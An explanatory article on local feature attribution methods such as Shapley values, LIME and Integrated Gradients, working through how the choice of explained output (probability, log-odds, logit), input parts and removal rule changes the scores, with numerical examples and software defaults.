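# Choosing the output, the input parts and the meaning of absence in local feature attribution

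## What has to be decided before an input part can be given a score

Local feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. They take one input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a sentence, and give each part of it a number. The number is positive if the part pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down. These methods are called local because they explain the output for one input, while global methods describe how a model behaves across a whole dataset.

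Developers often use such scores to check whether a model relies on the right things. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. But the scores for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

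Ribeiro and colleagues also sketch a medical case, in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. With numbers invented for illustration, the explanation could look like this:

| Item | Contribution to the probability of flu |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.30 |
| Sneezing | +0.35 |
| Headache | +0.25 |
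| No fatigue | −0.10 |
| Prediction | 0.80 |

Someone had to choose an explained output, a set of input parts and a removal rule before a program could fill in this table. The explained output is the single number that the scores divide up, here the probability of flu. The input parts are the units that receive scores, here three entries in the record. The model requires a value in every field, so the removal rule specifies what the model receives when a part is absent. The starting value of 0.30 depends on this rule because it is the model's output when all three entries are absent.

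### The explained output

A classifier typically computes one unnormalised score for each class, the logit of that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model does the same over its vocabulary, with one logit for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. A model with two classes can use a single logit, which equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the classes.

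Logits and probabilities rank the classes of one input in the same order, but the attribution scores add up to a different total for each. In the flu example, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80, so the scores must add up to 0.50. In log-odds, the same change is from −0.85 to 1.39, so the scores must add up to about 2.23. The log-odds scores are generally not the probability scores times a constant, because log-odds is a nonlinear function of probability.

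The literature has no common convention for which output to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, explain the logit whenever there are more than two classes. The output to explain can also be any other number that a program can compute from the model's output, including the size of the model's error.

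### The input parts

The numbers a model takes as input are often poor units for an explanation. An image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier may take embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the model's own features from an "interpretable representation", a vector with one entry for each part that a person can recognise. The entry is one if the part is present and zero if it is absent. The parts can be words in a text or superpixels (connected groups of similar pixels) in an image. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a function to convert each of these vectors into an input that the model can process.

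The choice of parts limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can convey what the model responds to. The number of parts also determines how much computation is needed, because d parts can be present or absent in 2^d combinations, which is 8 for three symptoms and more than a million for twenty superpixels.

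### The removal rule and the value function

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so defining the output "without" a part requires constructing a value function v(S), which gives the explained output when only the parts in the set S are present. Here x is the input, f is the explained output as a function of the input, and R is the set of parts not in S. Three constructions of v(S) recur in the literature.

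The simplest one uses a baseline, a fixed reference input x′ that supplies the values of the absent parts:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

Marginal removal replaces the single reference with a background distribution, a set of reference inputs. It draws the absent values from this set without regard to the values still present, and averages the output:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional removal also averages, but draws the absent values from their distribution given the values still present:

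v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The three removal rules can give different values even on a tiny dataset. Suppose the data has two columns, with half the rows equal to (0, 0) and half equal to (1, 1). Let f be the product of the columns, let the input be (1, 1), and keep only the first column. With the baseline (0, 0), v is f(1, 0) = 0. Under marginal removal, the second value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so v is 0.5. Under conditional removal, a 1 in the first column guarantees a 1 in the second, so v is 1. The baseline and marginal rules both run the model on (1, 0), a row that never occurs in the data. The model's output on such an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in training, may mean little.

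Baselines are easy to use, but the choice of one is hard to justify. A baseline has to be a possible input, so its values can be ambiguous. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out that a black pixel can mean either "missing" or "black". In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show the same problem in a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With zeros as the baseline, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if the table codes male as 0. If the table codes male as 1 and the model's coefficients change to keep its predictions the same, the score is −10.

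A background distribution avoids relying on one arbitrary reference, but it requires a choice between marginal (interventional) and conditional (observational) removal. The two agree when the features are independent and can give different scores when they are correlated. Usage is unsettled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and omits the marginal one. But marginal removal was the default in the software package for SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, when Covert, Lundberg and Lee surveyed the field in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). SHAP's definition adds to the confusion because Lundberg and Lee used conditional expectations, then approximated them by treating the features as independent to make the computation feasible.

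### From a value function to scores

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. Applied to a prediction, it starts with every part absent and adds the parts one at a time in some order, noting how much v changes at each step. The score of a part is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, with d parts and the sum running over every set S that does not contain part i:

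φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, and compare two baselines:

| Baseline | v, both absent | v, only x₁ present | v, only x₂ present | v, both present | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
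| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Starting from (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until the second factor is added and then rises to 6, in either order, so each factor gets 3. Starting from (1, 1), adding x₁ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and adding it second raises the output from 3 to 6. These increases of 1 and 3 average 2, which is the score for x₁. For x₂ the increases are 2 and 4, which average 3. The rows use the same model and input, so the scores differ only because the starting point does.

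The division into parts also affects the scores. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, each factor gets 1/3. If the user treats x₁ and x₂ as one part, that part gets 1/2 and x₃ gets the other 1/2. The score of x₃ rises by half because x₁ and x₂ were grouped. Such grouping is routine. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source attribution library, recommends it for image regions.

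Shapley values owe much of their standing to a uniqueness theorem. They are the only scores that add up to the total, treat interchangeable parts alike, give zero to parts that never change the value function v, and add when two value functions are added. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observe that the theorem takes v as given. The scores are therefore unique only once a removal rule has been chosen to build v from the model. Researchers who all cite the theorem have built v differently and arrived at very different scores for the same prediction.

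LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input. It draws random on/off vectors z, converts each into an input, records the explained output, and gives more weight to vectors that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear function that best matches these outputs:

minimise over b₀, …, b_d:  Σ_z π(z) · [ v(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b_d z_d ]² + Ω(b)

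Here v(z) is the explained output when the parts marked 1 in z are present, π(z) is the weight, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficients b₁ to b_d are the scores. In the product example with baseline (0, 0), a fit that weights all four on/off vectors equally and has no penalty gives scores of 3 and 3. If each switched-off factor halves a vector's weight, the scores are 4 and 4. They are higher because the weights favour vectors near the full input, where removing either factor reduces the output to 0.

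Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this regression return Shapley values. With no penalty, the weight for a vector with k of its d parts present is (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly at the empty and the full input. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting this regression to a sample of vectors.

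Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does not switch parts on and off. It moves the whole input along a straight line from the baseline x′ to x and accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature's contribution. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a score based on that gradient would also be zero, even though the output depends only on x. The integral includes the stretch where the function rises, so it gives x a score of 1. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees, but it takes little compute. Sundararajan and colleagues report 20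 to 300 gradient calls per explanation, regardless of the number of features.

On the product x₁·x₂, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value from both baselines, but the two methods can differ. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have been changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", although they proposed Integrated Gradients themselves.

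Both sets of scores for min(x₁, x₂) add up to 1. They satisfy completeness, which means that the scores sum to the explained output minus its value at the reference.

φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all parts) − v(no parts)

With a single baseline x′, completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′). The property is also called efficiency, summation-to-delta or local accuracy. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy it by construction, but LIME in general does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, since each score becomes a share of a definite quantity. That quantity is always a difference from a reference, so the scores can't be properly interpreted unless the reference is stated.

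Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Researchers commonly test the ranking of the parts with two procedures from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). In the deletion test, they remove parts in order from the highest score to the lowest, and a fast fall in the predicted class's probability is a good result. In the insertion test, they add parts in the same order to an emptied input, and a fast rise is a good result.

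### A common description of the methods

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing methods, which their inventors had presented in very different terms, follow one pattern. Each removes groups of features from a model and measures what happens. Three choices specify such a method completely: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the effects of the removals. Six of the methods look like this:

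| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Change when one feature is absent |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean output when the feature is present |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | Prediction | Shapley value |
| PredDiff | Conditional | Prediction | Change when one feature is absent |
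| LossSHAP | Conditional | Error on this input | Shapley value |

The table shows which methods are similar. For example, Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in what they replace an absent feature with. The choices are independent of each other, so Covert and colleagues could recombine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

The "behaviour" column refers to the explained output, and the choice of output can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the patient in the flu example turns out not to have flu. Sneezing raised the predicted probability of flu, so its score for the prediction is positive. LossSHAP scores features by whether they make the prediction more correct, so it gives sneezing a negative score.

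The "summary" column can matter as much as the removal rule. In the product example with baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives 6 to each factor, because removing either one changes the output from 6 to 0. A summary that adds each factor alone to the empty input gives 0 to both. The Shapley value gives 3 to each. All three correctly summarize the same four values of v, but only the Shapley value satisfies completeness.

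The framework takes the features as given, so it doesn't cover how to divide a sentence or a photograph into parts. It also leaves out gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, even though their users still have to choose an output to explain and a baseline.

### Why two correct attributions can differ

Together, these decisions determine which question the scores answer. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model simple enough to rule out estimation error. It predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If the person wants to know where to put the next dollar, the right scores are the rates of return, 1.05 and 10, and the second investment ranks higher. Suppose instead that the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and asks where the final $115,000 came from. Measured from a baseline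 of zero, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000, so the first now ranks higher, and each ranking is correct for the question asked.

Disagreement of this kind is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Some disagreements, however, come from estimation errors, such as estimating a Shapley value from too few sampled orders or estimating a conditional expectation badly.

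When the question is clear, it can guide the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a loan applicant whom a bank's model has rejected. They suggest that if the applicant wants to know what to change, the baseline should match the applicant on everything unchangeable, such as age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the whole difference in the output is attributed to things the applicant can change, such as finishing school. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises older applicants needs a baseline with a different age.

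## A two-class model explained in probabilities, log-odds and bits

In a model with two classes, one probability p fixes the whole prediction, since the other class has probability 1 − p. The explained output can still be p itself, its logarithm or the log-odds. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko named this choice early, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). They score a feature by comparing the prediction for the full input with the prediction when that feature's value is unknown. If p is the probability of a class in the first case and q in the second, they offer three ways to measure the difference:

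Probability difference: p − q

Information difference: log₂ p − log₂ q

Weight of evidence: log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(q/(1 − q))

The quantity −log₂ p is the surprise, in bits, of learning that the class is the true one, so the information difference is a reduction in surprise. The weight of evidence is a change in log-odds. Because the logarithm has base 2, one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

Their example is a classifier that follows the rule C = A1 AND (A2 = A3) and ignores a fourth binary feature, A4. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) belongs to class 1. When A1 is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of class 1 drops from 1 to 0.5. The score of A1 is then:

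| Scale | Score for class 1 | Score for class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Information (bits) | 0.92 | −3.17 |
| Weight of evidence (bits) | 4.09 | −4.09 |

The information score depends on which class is being explained. Raising a class's probability from 0.5 can remove at most one bit of surprise, but the surprise at the other class grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. A user who asks "why class 1?" therefore gets a small score for A1 (0.92 bits), while a user who asks "why not class 0?" gets a score more than three times as large (3.17 bits). The weight of evidence is the sum of the two, 4.09 bits, and only its sign changes with the class.

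A probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the finite scores in the table must come from a corrected probability. They match a probability of 17/18, which the Laplace correction gives if the training data are the 16 rows of the truth table. The correction adds one imaginary example to each class, turning 16 out of 16 into 17 out of 18. The odds are then 17 to 1, and the score is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. If the training data held each row 100 times, the odds would be 1,601 to 1 and the score 10.6 bits, for the same rule and the same input. The log-odds score of a near-certain prediction depends heavily on the smoothing.

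### One value at a time, or all subsets

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko make a feature's value unknown in one of two ways. If the model accepts a code for missing values, they enter that code. Otherwise they try each possible value of the feature and average the predictions, weighted by how often each value occurs in the training data. This averaging is marginal removal applied to a single part. Entering the code can have a different effect. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid the code because a tree model sends missing values down branches it learned from incomplete records, and those branches need not represent an average over the omitted feature.

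Removing one value at a time fails when either of two values would be enough for the prediction, as Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko acknowledge. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression (1 OR 1). If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same holds for the second, so both get a score of zero.

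To fix this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko look at every subset of the values. The probability that the result is 1 is 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 when either one is known. They split the rise of 1/4 equally, giving each value 1/8, and prove that this way of splitting always yields the Shapley value. The output they explain is the probability of a class, usually the predicted one, and they average over all possible feature values with equal weight, not by frequency.

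The same procedure changes the scores in the 2008 example. Hiding A1, A2 or A3 alone halves the probability, so each scores 0.5. These scores add up to 1.5, but the probability rises by only 0.75, from 0.25 with everything hidden to 1 with everything known. The Shapley values do add up to 0.75, with 1/3 for A1 and 5/24 (about 0.21) each for A2 and A3. A1 now scores highest because it raises the probability even when it is the only known value, whereas A2 and A3 raise it only when both are known.

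Changing the scale does not fix the weakness of scoring inputs one at a time. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that, for the weight of evidence, these scores can add up to less or more than the total. If two inputs record the same missed payment, each scores zero because the other remains. If the risk instead depends on whether two coin flips differ, each flip gets all the evidence, and the scores add up to twice the total. The 2008 and 2010 methods are still available, as EXPLAIN and IME, in an R package that Robnik-Šikonja describes in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*.

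### Effects that add in log-odds interact in probability

Logistic regression adds up one term per feature. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In a two-class model the sum z is normally the log-odds, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flattens toward both ends. An effect of +2 in natural log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if z starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if z starts at 4. *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models*, a tutorial for Seldon's explanation library Alibi, gives β·p(1 − p) as the rate at which a feature with coefficient β changes the probability. This rate is 0.25β at p = 0.5 and 0.018β at p = 0.982. With more than two classes, the softmax replaces the logistic function.

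A feature's effect on the probability therefore depends on what the other features have already done, even in a model without a single interaction in log-odds. This can change the ranking. Suppose a model starts at log-odds 0 and three features, a, b and c, contribute +2, −2.05 and +4. In log-odds these numbers are the Shapley values, and b has a slightly larger effect than a. For the probability, the Shapley values are about 0.227, −0.217 and 0.472, so a now ranks above b. The table shows how a and b change the probability at each point at which they can enter:

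| Already present | Change from adding a | Change from adding b | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.381 | −0.386 | 1/3 |
| Only the other of a and b | +0.373 | −0.393 | 1/6 |
| Only c | +0.016 | −0.107 | 1/6 |
| Both other features | +0.106 | −0.016 | 1/3 |

The last row determines the ranking. When b enters last, a and c have already raised the probability to 0.998, so a drop of 2.05 in log-odds lowers it only slightly. When a enters last, b has kept the probability down to 0.875, so a still has room to raise it. The "only c" row favours b by a similar margin but has half the weight.

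SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives a more extreme example. Its invented model adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5, as it is in 6% of the background data. For an input that meets neither condition, A scores −0.506 and B scores −6 in log-odds, but in probability they score −0.113 and −0.027. B dominates the log-odds explanation because the missing +100 is so large. In probability, B's effect is limited because a probability cannot exceed 1, and its score is small because few background inputs meet its condition.

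Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often such disagreements occur. They simulated a million inputs to a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features, and also explained a third output, the yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 0.5. With an average log-odds of 1 and feature effects that have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the explanations disagreed this often:

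| Outputs compared | Opposite sign for a feature | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

The counts include reversals between two scores that are both close to zero, so they overstate how often a reader would be misled. They also depend heavily on the spread of the log-odds. When Kumar and Chandran shrank the standard deviations to 0.02 and 0.01, log-odds and probability disagreed on the sign in only 0.23% of cases, because a short stretch of the logistic curve is almost straight.

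The sign can change because a probability score also reflects the removal of uncertainty. Suppose the log-odds are 1 + x, where x is −3, 0 or 3 with equal chance, and the input has x = 0. This is the average value of x, so the feature's log-odds score is 0. The probability at x = 0 is 0.73, but the average probability over the three values is 0.61, because the probability falls more at x = −3 than it rises at x = 3. The feature's probability score is therefore +0.12.

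### Averaging before or after the conversion

Two sets of scores can differ even when both are in log-odds, depending on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on the values of the absent features. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Shapley values of a model's log-odds output normally use the average log-odds. The weight of evidence uses the log-odds of the average probability, because it compares this applicant's risk with the default rate among applicants whose remaining record is the same, and a default rate is an average of probabilities.

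If a model with one feature gives the input log-odds of 4, the score is 2 by the first calculation and 2.95 by the second. Both scores are in log-odds and satisfy completeness.

### What the software explains by default

The SHAP package released version 0.52.0 in May 2026, according to its *Release notes*. Its explainers for tree models and for arbitrary functions have different defaults, and Alibi, which wraps them, keeps the same ones:

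| Explainer | Default | What the default explains | How to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeExplainer (SHAP), TreeShap (Alibi) | model_output="raw" | Whatever the trees add up to | model_output="probability", with a background dataset |
| KernelExplainer (SHAP), KernelShap (Alibi) | link="identity" | Whatever the supplied function returns | link="logit", if the function returns probabilities |

The SHAP tree explainer's "raw" output is the log-odds for two-class boosted models from XGBoost and LightGBM, but the probability of each class for a scikit-learn random forest. Replacing a random forest with a boosted model can therefore change the scores from probabilities to log-odds, even if the explanation code stays the same.

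According to the SHAP documentation, the kernel explainer's "logit" link averages probabilities but reports attributions in log-odds, so it gives 2.95 in the one-feature example, whereas the tree explainer's raw output gives 2. Alibi's default link is "identity", but Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide uses "logit" for classifiers that output probabilities. The logit link can cause errors because log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. A GitHub bug report, *KernelShap returns no explanations when link='logit'*, describes a case in which a single prediction of exactly 0 or 1 left the whole batch without explanations. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this error by clipping probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 before converting them to log-odds.

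According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, the tree explainer's "probability" option makes SHAP compute the scores in log-odds and then transform them so that they sum to the change in probability. Seldon's *TreeSHAP* guide explains such conversions as an approximate rescaling. With a single baseline, rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor. In the example with effects of +2, −2.05 and +4, the factor is 0.1218 and the scores become 0.244, −0.250 and 0.487. Their sum is correct, but b still ranks above a in absolute size, the reverse of their order in the exact Shapley values of the probability. To get those exact values, the developer can pass the model's probability function to the kernel explainer and keep the "identity" link.

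Rescaling can still reorder features across a dataset, because the factor differs from one prediction to the next. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows this with two summary plots of the same tree model, one in log-odds and one with the scores rescaled to probability.

### Choosing between the scales

The main argument for log-odds is that they do not saturate. In a logistic regression with independent features, a feature's log-odds score is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, whatever the other features are, so the same effect gets the same score whether or not a patient is already at high risk. This matters most for rare outcomes. A rise in risk from 0.1% to 1% is a change of 2.3 in log-odds but only 0.009 in probability, so a tenfold increase would barely show in a chart of probability scores. Some methods that trace generated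 text to its context fit their linear models to log-odds for similar reasons.

Log-odds also keep the evidence separate from the starting point. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. This raises a probability of 1% to about 2% and a probability of 40% to about 57%, but the evidence is one bit in both cases. The scores of several pieces of evidence simply add up only if the pieces are independent given the class. Otherwise each piece has to be assessed given the ones before it, so its score depends on the order.

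Log-odds scores also keep their ranking when developers recalibrate a classifier by stretching and shifting its log-odds, as they often do. For a fixed input and fixed references, this multiplies all the log-odds scores by the same number, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, whereas the ranking of probability scores can change. Log-odds scores are also easy to compute for logistic regression under marginal removal. Computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard in general, even when the features are independent, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) suggests explaining the odds instead, which allow exact computation because the features' effects multiply.

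Probability has the advantage that more people can read it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues dispute this, citing laboratory studies in which people's stated confidence was proportional to log-odds. But when the researchers interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who used their tool, some struggled even with the prior probabilities of the classes. A report for patients or loan applicants can hardly assume that its readers understand more than these practitioners did.

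Probability is also more directly related to the consequences of a decision. If a lender loses $10,000 on each default, a feature that raises the probability of default by 0.1 adds $1,000 to the expected loss, whatever the starting probability. The SHAP documentation compares a rise from 98% to 99.99% with one from 50% to 60%. The first takes about 13 times as much evidence but changes the probability by only a fifth as much, so a lender who cares about expected losses should give more weight to the second.

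Probability is also the better choice for comparing models. Seldon's tutorial warns that adding a relevant new feature to a logistic regression can change the coefficient of an old one even if the two features are uncorrelated, so the same log-odds score can mean different things in two models. Average effects on the probability are generally more stable.

Kumar and Chandran recommend matching the explained output to the use of the model. A bank that estimates default rates should explain the probability, and one that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision itself. Scores for the decision can be quite different from scores in log-odds. Suppose two features each add 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds, and applications are accepted above 0. Across applicants, the first feature's effect has a standard deviation of 2 and the second's has a standard deviation of 0.05. Both features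 score 0.1 in log-odds. For the decision, their formula gives 0.48 to the first and 0.02 to the second, because the first feature's value nearly determines the outcome, while the second's barely helps predict it. The drawback of explaining the decision is that it jumps at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can receive very different explanations.

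## An image classifier explained before and after the softmax

In an image classifier with a thousand classes, the probability of each class depends on all thousand logits. Explaining the logit of "tiger cat" is therefore different from explaining its probability, and a region of a photograph can raise one while lowering the other.

Researchers have used both the probability and the logit since the early gradient-based explanations. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated class probabilities in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman differentiated the logit instead in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their saliency map shows the size of this gradient at each pixel, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most.

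Simonyan and colleagues justified using logits for a different task, generating an image that scores as highly as possible for a given class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of the other classes, and the resulting image may not show much of the class itself. When they tried optimising the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". They also used logits for their saliency maps, but gave no separate argument for doing so. Their reason does not automatically apply there, because someone who asks why a network chose "tiger cat" may well want to know which regions ruled out the alternatives.

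Logit gradients are still the more common choice, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), although that paper uses the negative log-probability because that fits its theory of how training shapes the gradients.

### The gradient of a probability

The logarithm of the softmax is log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_c is the logit of the explained class c. Differentiating both sides with respect to an input feature x, and multiplying by p_c, gives:

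dp_c/dx = p_c · ( dz_c/dx − Σ_k p_k · dz_k/dx )

The sum is the average effect of x on all the logits, weighted by probability. The gradient is positive only if x raises the target's logit by more than this average. Because the probabilities sum to one, the formula is equivalent to a comparison with each rival class:

dp_c/dx = p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · ( dz_c/dx − dz_k/dx )

The gradient weights each rival class k in proportion to its probability p_k. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches one. When p_c is 0.999, the weights p_c · p_k add up to about 0.001, and even a feature with a strong effect on the logits gets a tiny gradient.

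The comparison with rival classes also affects the score when a whole part is added or removed. If a part of the image raises every logit by 2, it scores 2 when the explained output is a logit. It scores 0 when the output is a softmax probability, because the numerator and every term of the denominator grow by the same factor, e², which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same result for gradients. If every logit has the same gradient with respect to a feature, the gradient of each probability is zero, however large the logits' gradient is.

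The two scores can also have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier has two classes with equal logits, and adding a part raises the target's logit by 1 and the other class's by 3. Before the softmax, the part scores +1, which looks like support for the target. After the softmax, it scores −0.38, because the target's probability falls from 0.50 to e¹/(e¹ + e³) = 0.12.

### The same predictions from different logits

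The factor that cancels in the softmax can vary with the input. Adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. A classifier's predictions therefore do not determine its logit gradients.

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its logits for two classes are 2x and 0. Subtracting 2x from both logits gives 0 and −2x and leaves the first class's probability at 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). But the gradient of the first class's logit changes from 2 to 0, so x looks important to the prediction before the subtraction and irrelevant after it. Lerma and Lucas note that two training runs could produce networks that differ in this way. The networks' saliency maps would be identical if computed from probabilities but could be very different if computed from logits.

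Class activation maps have the same problem. A convolutional network computes a stack of activation maps, coarse grids that show where in the picture each learned feature occurs. In the original method, each class has one weight per activation map, and its heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every class's weight for one map raises all the logits equally. The probabilities stay the same, but the heatmap becomes brighter wherever that activation map is large.

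Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Yet logit-based saliency maps of ordinary networks often pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because exp(z_c) acts as a rough, unnormalised estimate of how common an image is among images of class c. The logit gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of the class.

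Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding a term to the training objective that pulled the implicit estimate closer to the real distribution of images made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the estimate away made the gradients less structured and less explanatory. If they are right, a logit gradient shows what makes the picture look like a tiger cat, while a probability gradient shows what makes the classifier favor tiger cat over the other classes.

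### Outputs that compare the classes

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends explaining the logit and then correcting for the common shift. Its method, DeepLIFT, takes the difference between the output and its value at a reference input and divides it among the features by working backwards through the network.

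They prefer logits because a saturated probability distorts comparisons between inputs. Suppose a model's log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0). At the input (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, so x₁ scores 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability rises by the same amount, but the increase is split equally between the two features, so the score of x₁ falls to 0.25 even though its value has doubled. In log-odds, its score doubles from 50 to 100.

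To remove the common shift, DeepLIFT subtracts a feature's mean contribution over all n classes from its contribution C_c to the target:

C′_c = C_c − (1/n) Σ_j C_j

The part that raises every logit by 2 now scores 0. The part that raises the target by 1 and its only rival by 3 scores 1 − 2 = −1, which has the right sign. But the plain mean gives every class equal weight, however improbable. Suppose the classifier has another 998 classes with negligible probability, whose logits the part does not affect. The mean contribution drops from 2 to 0.004 and the part scores +0.996, although it still lowers the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.12.

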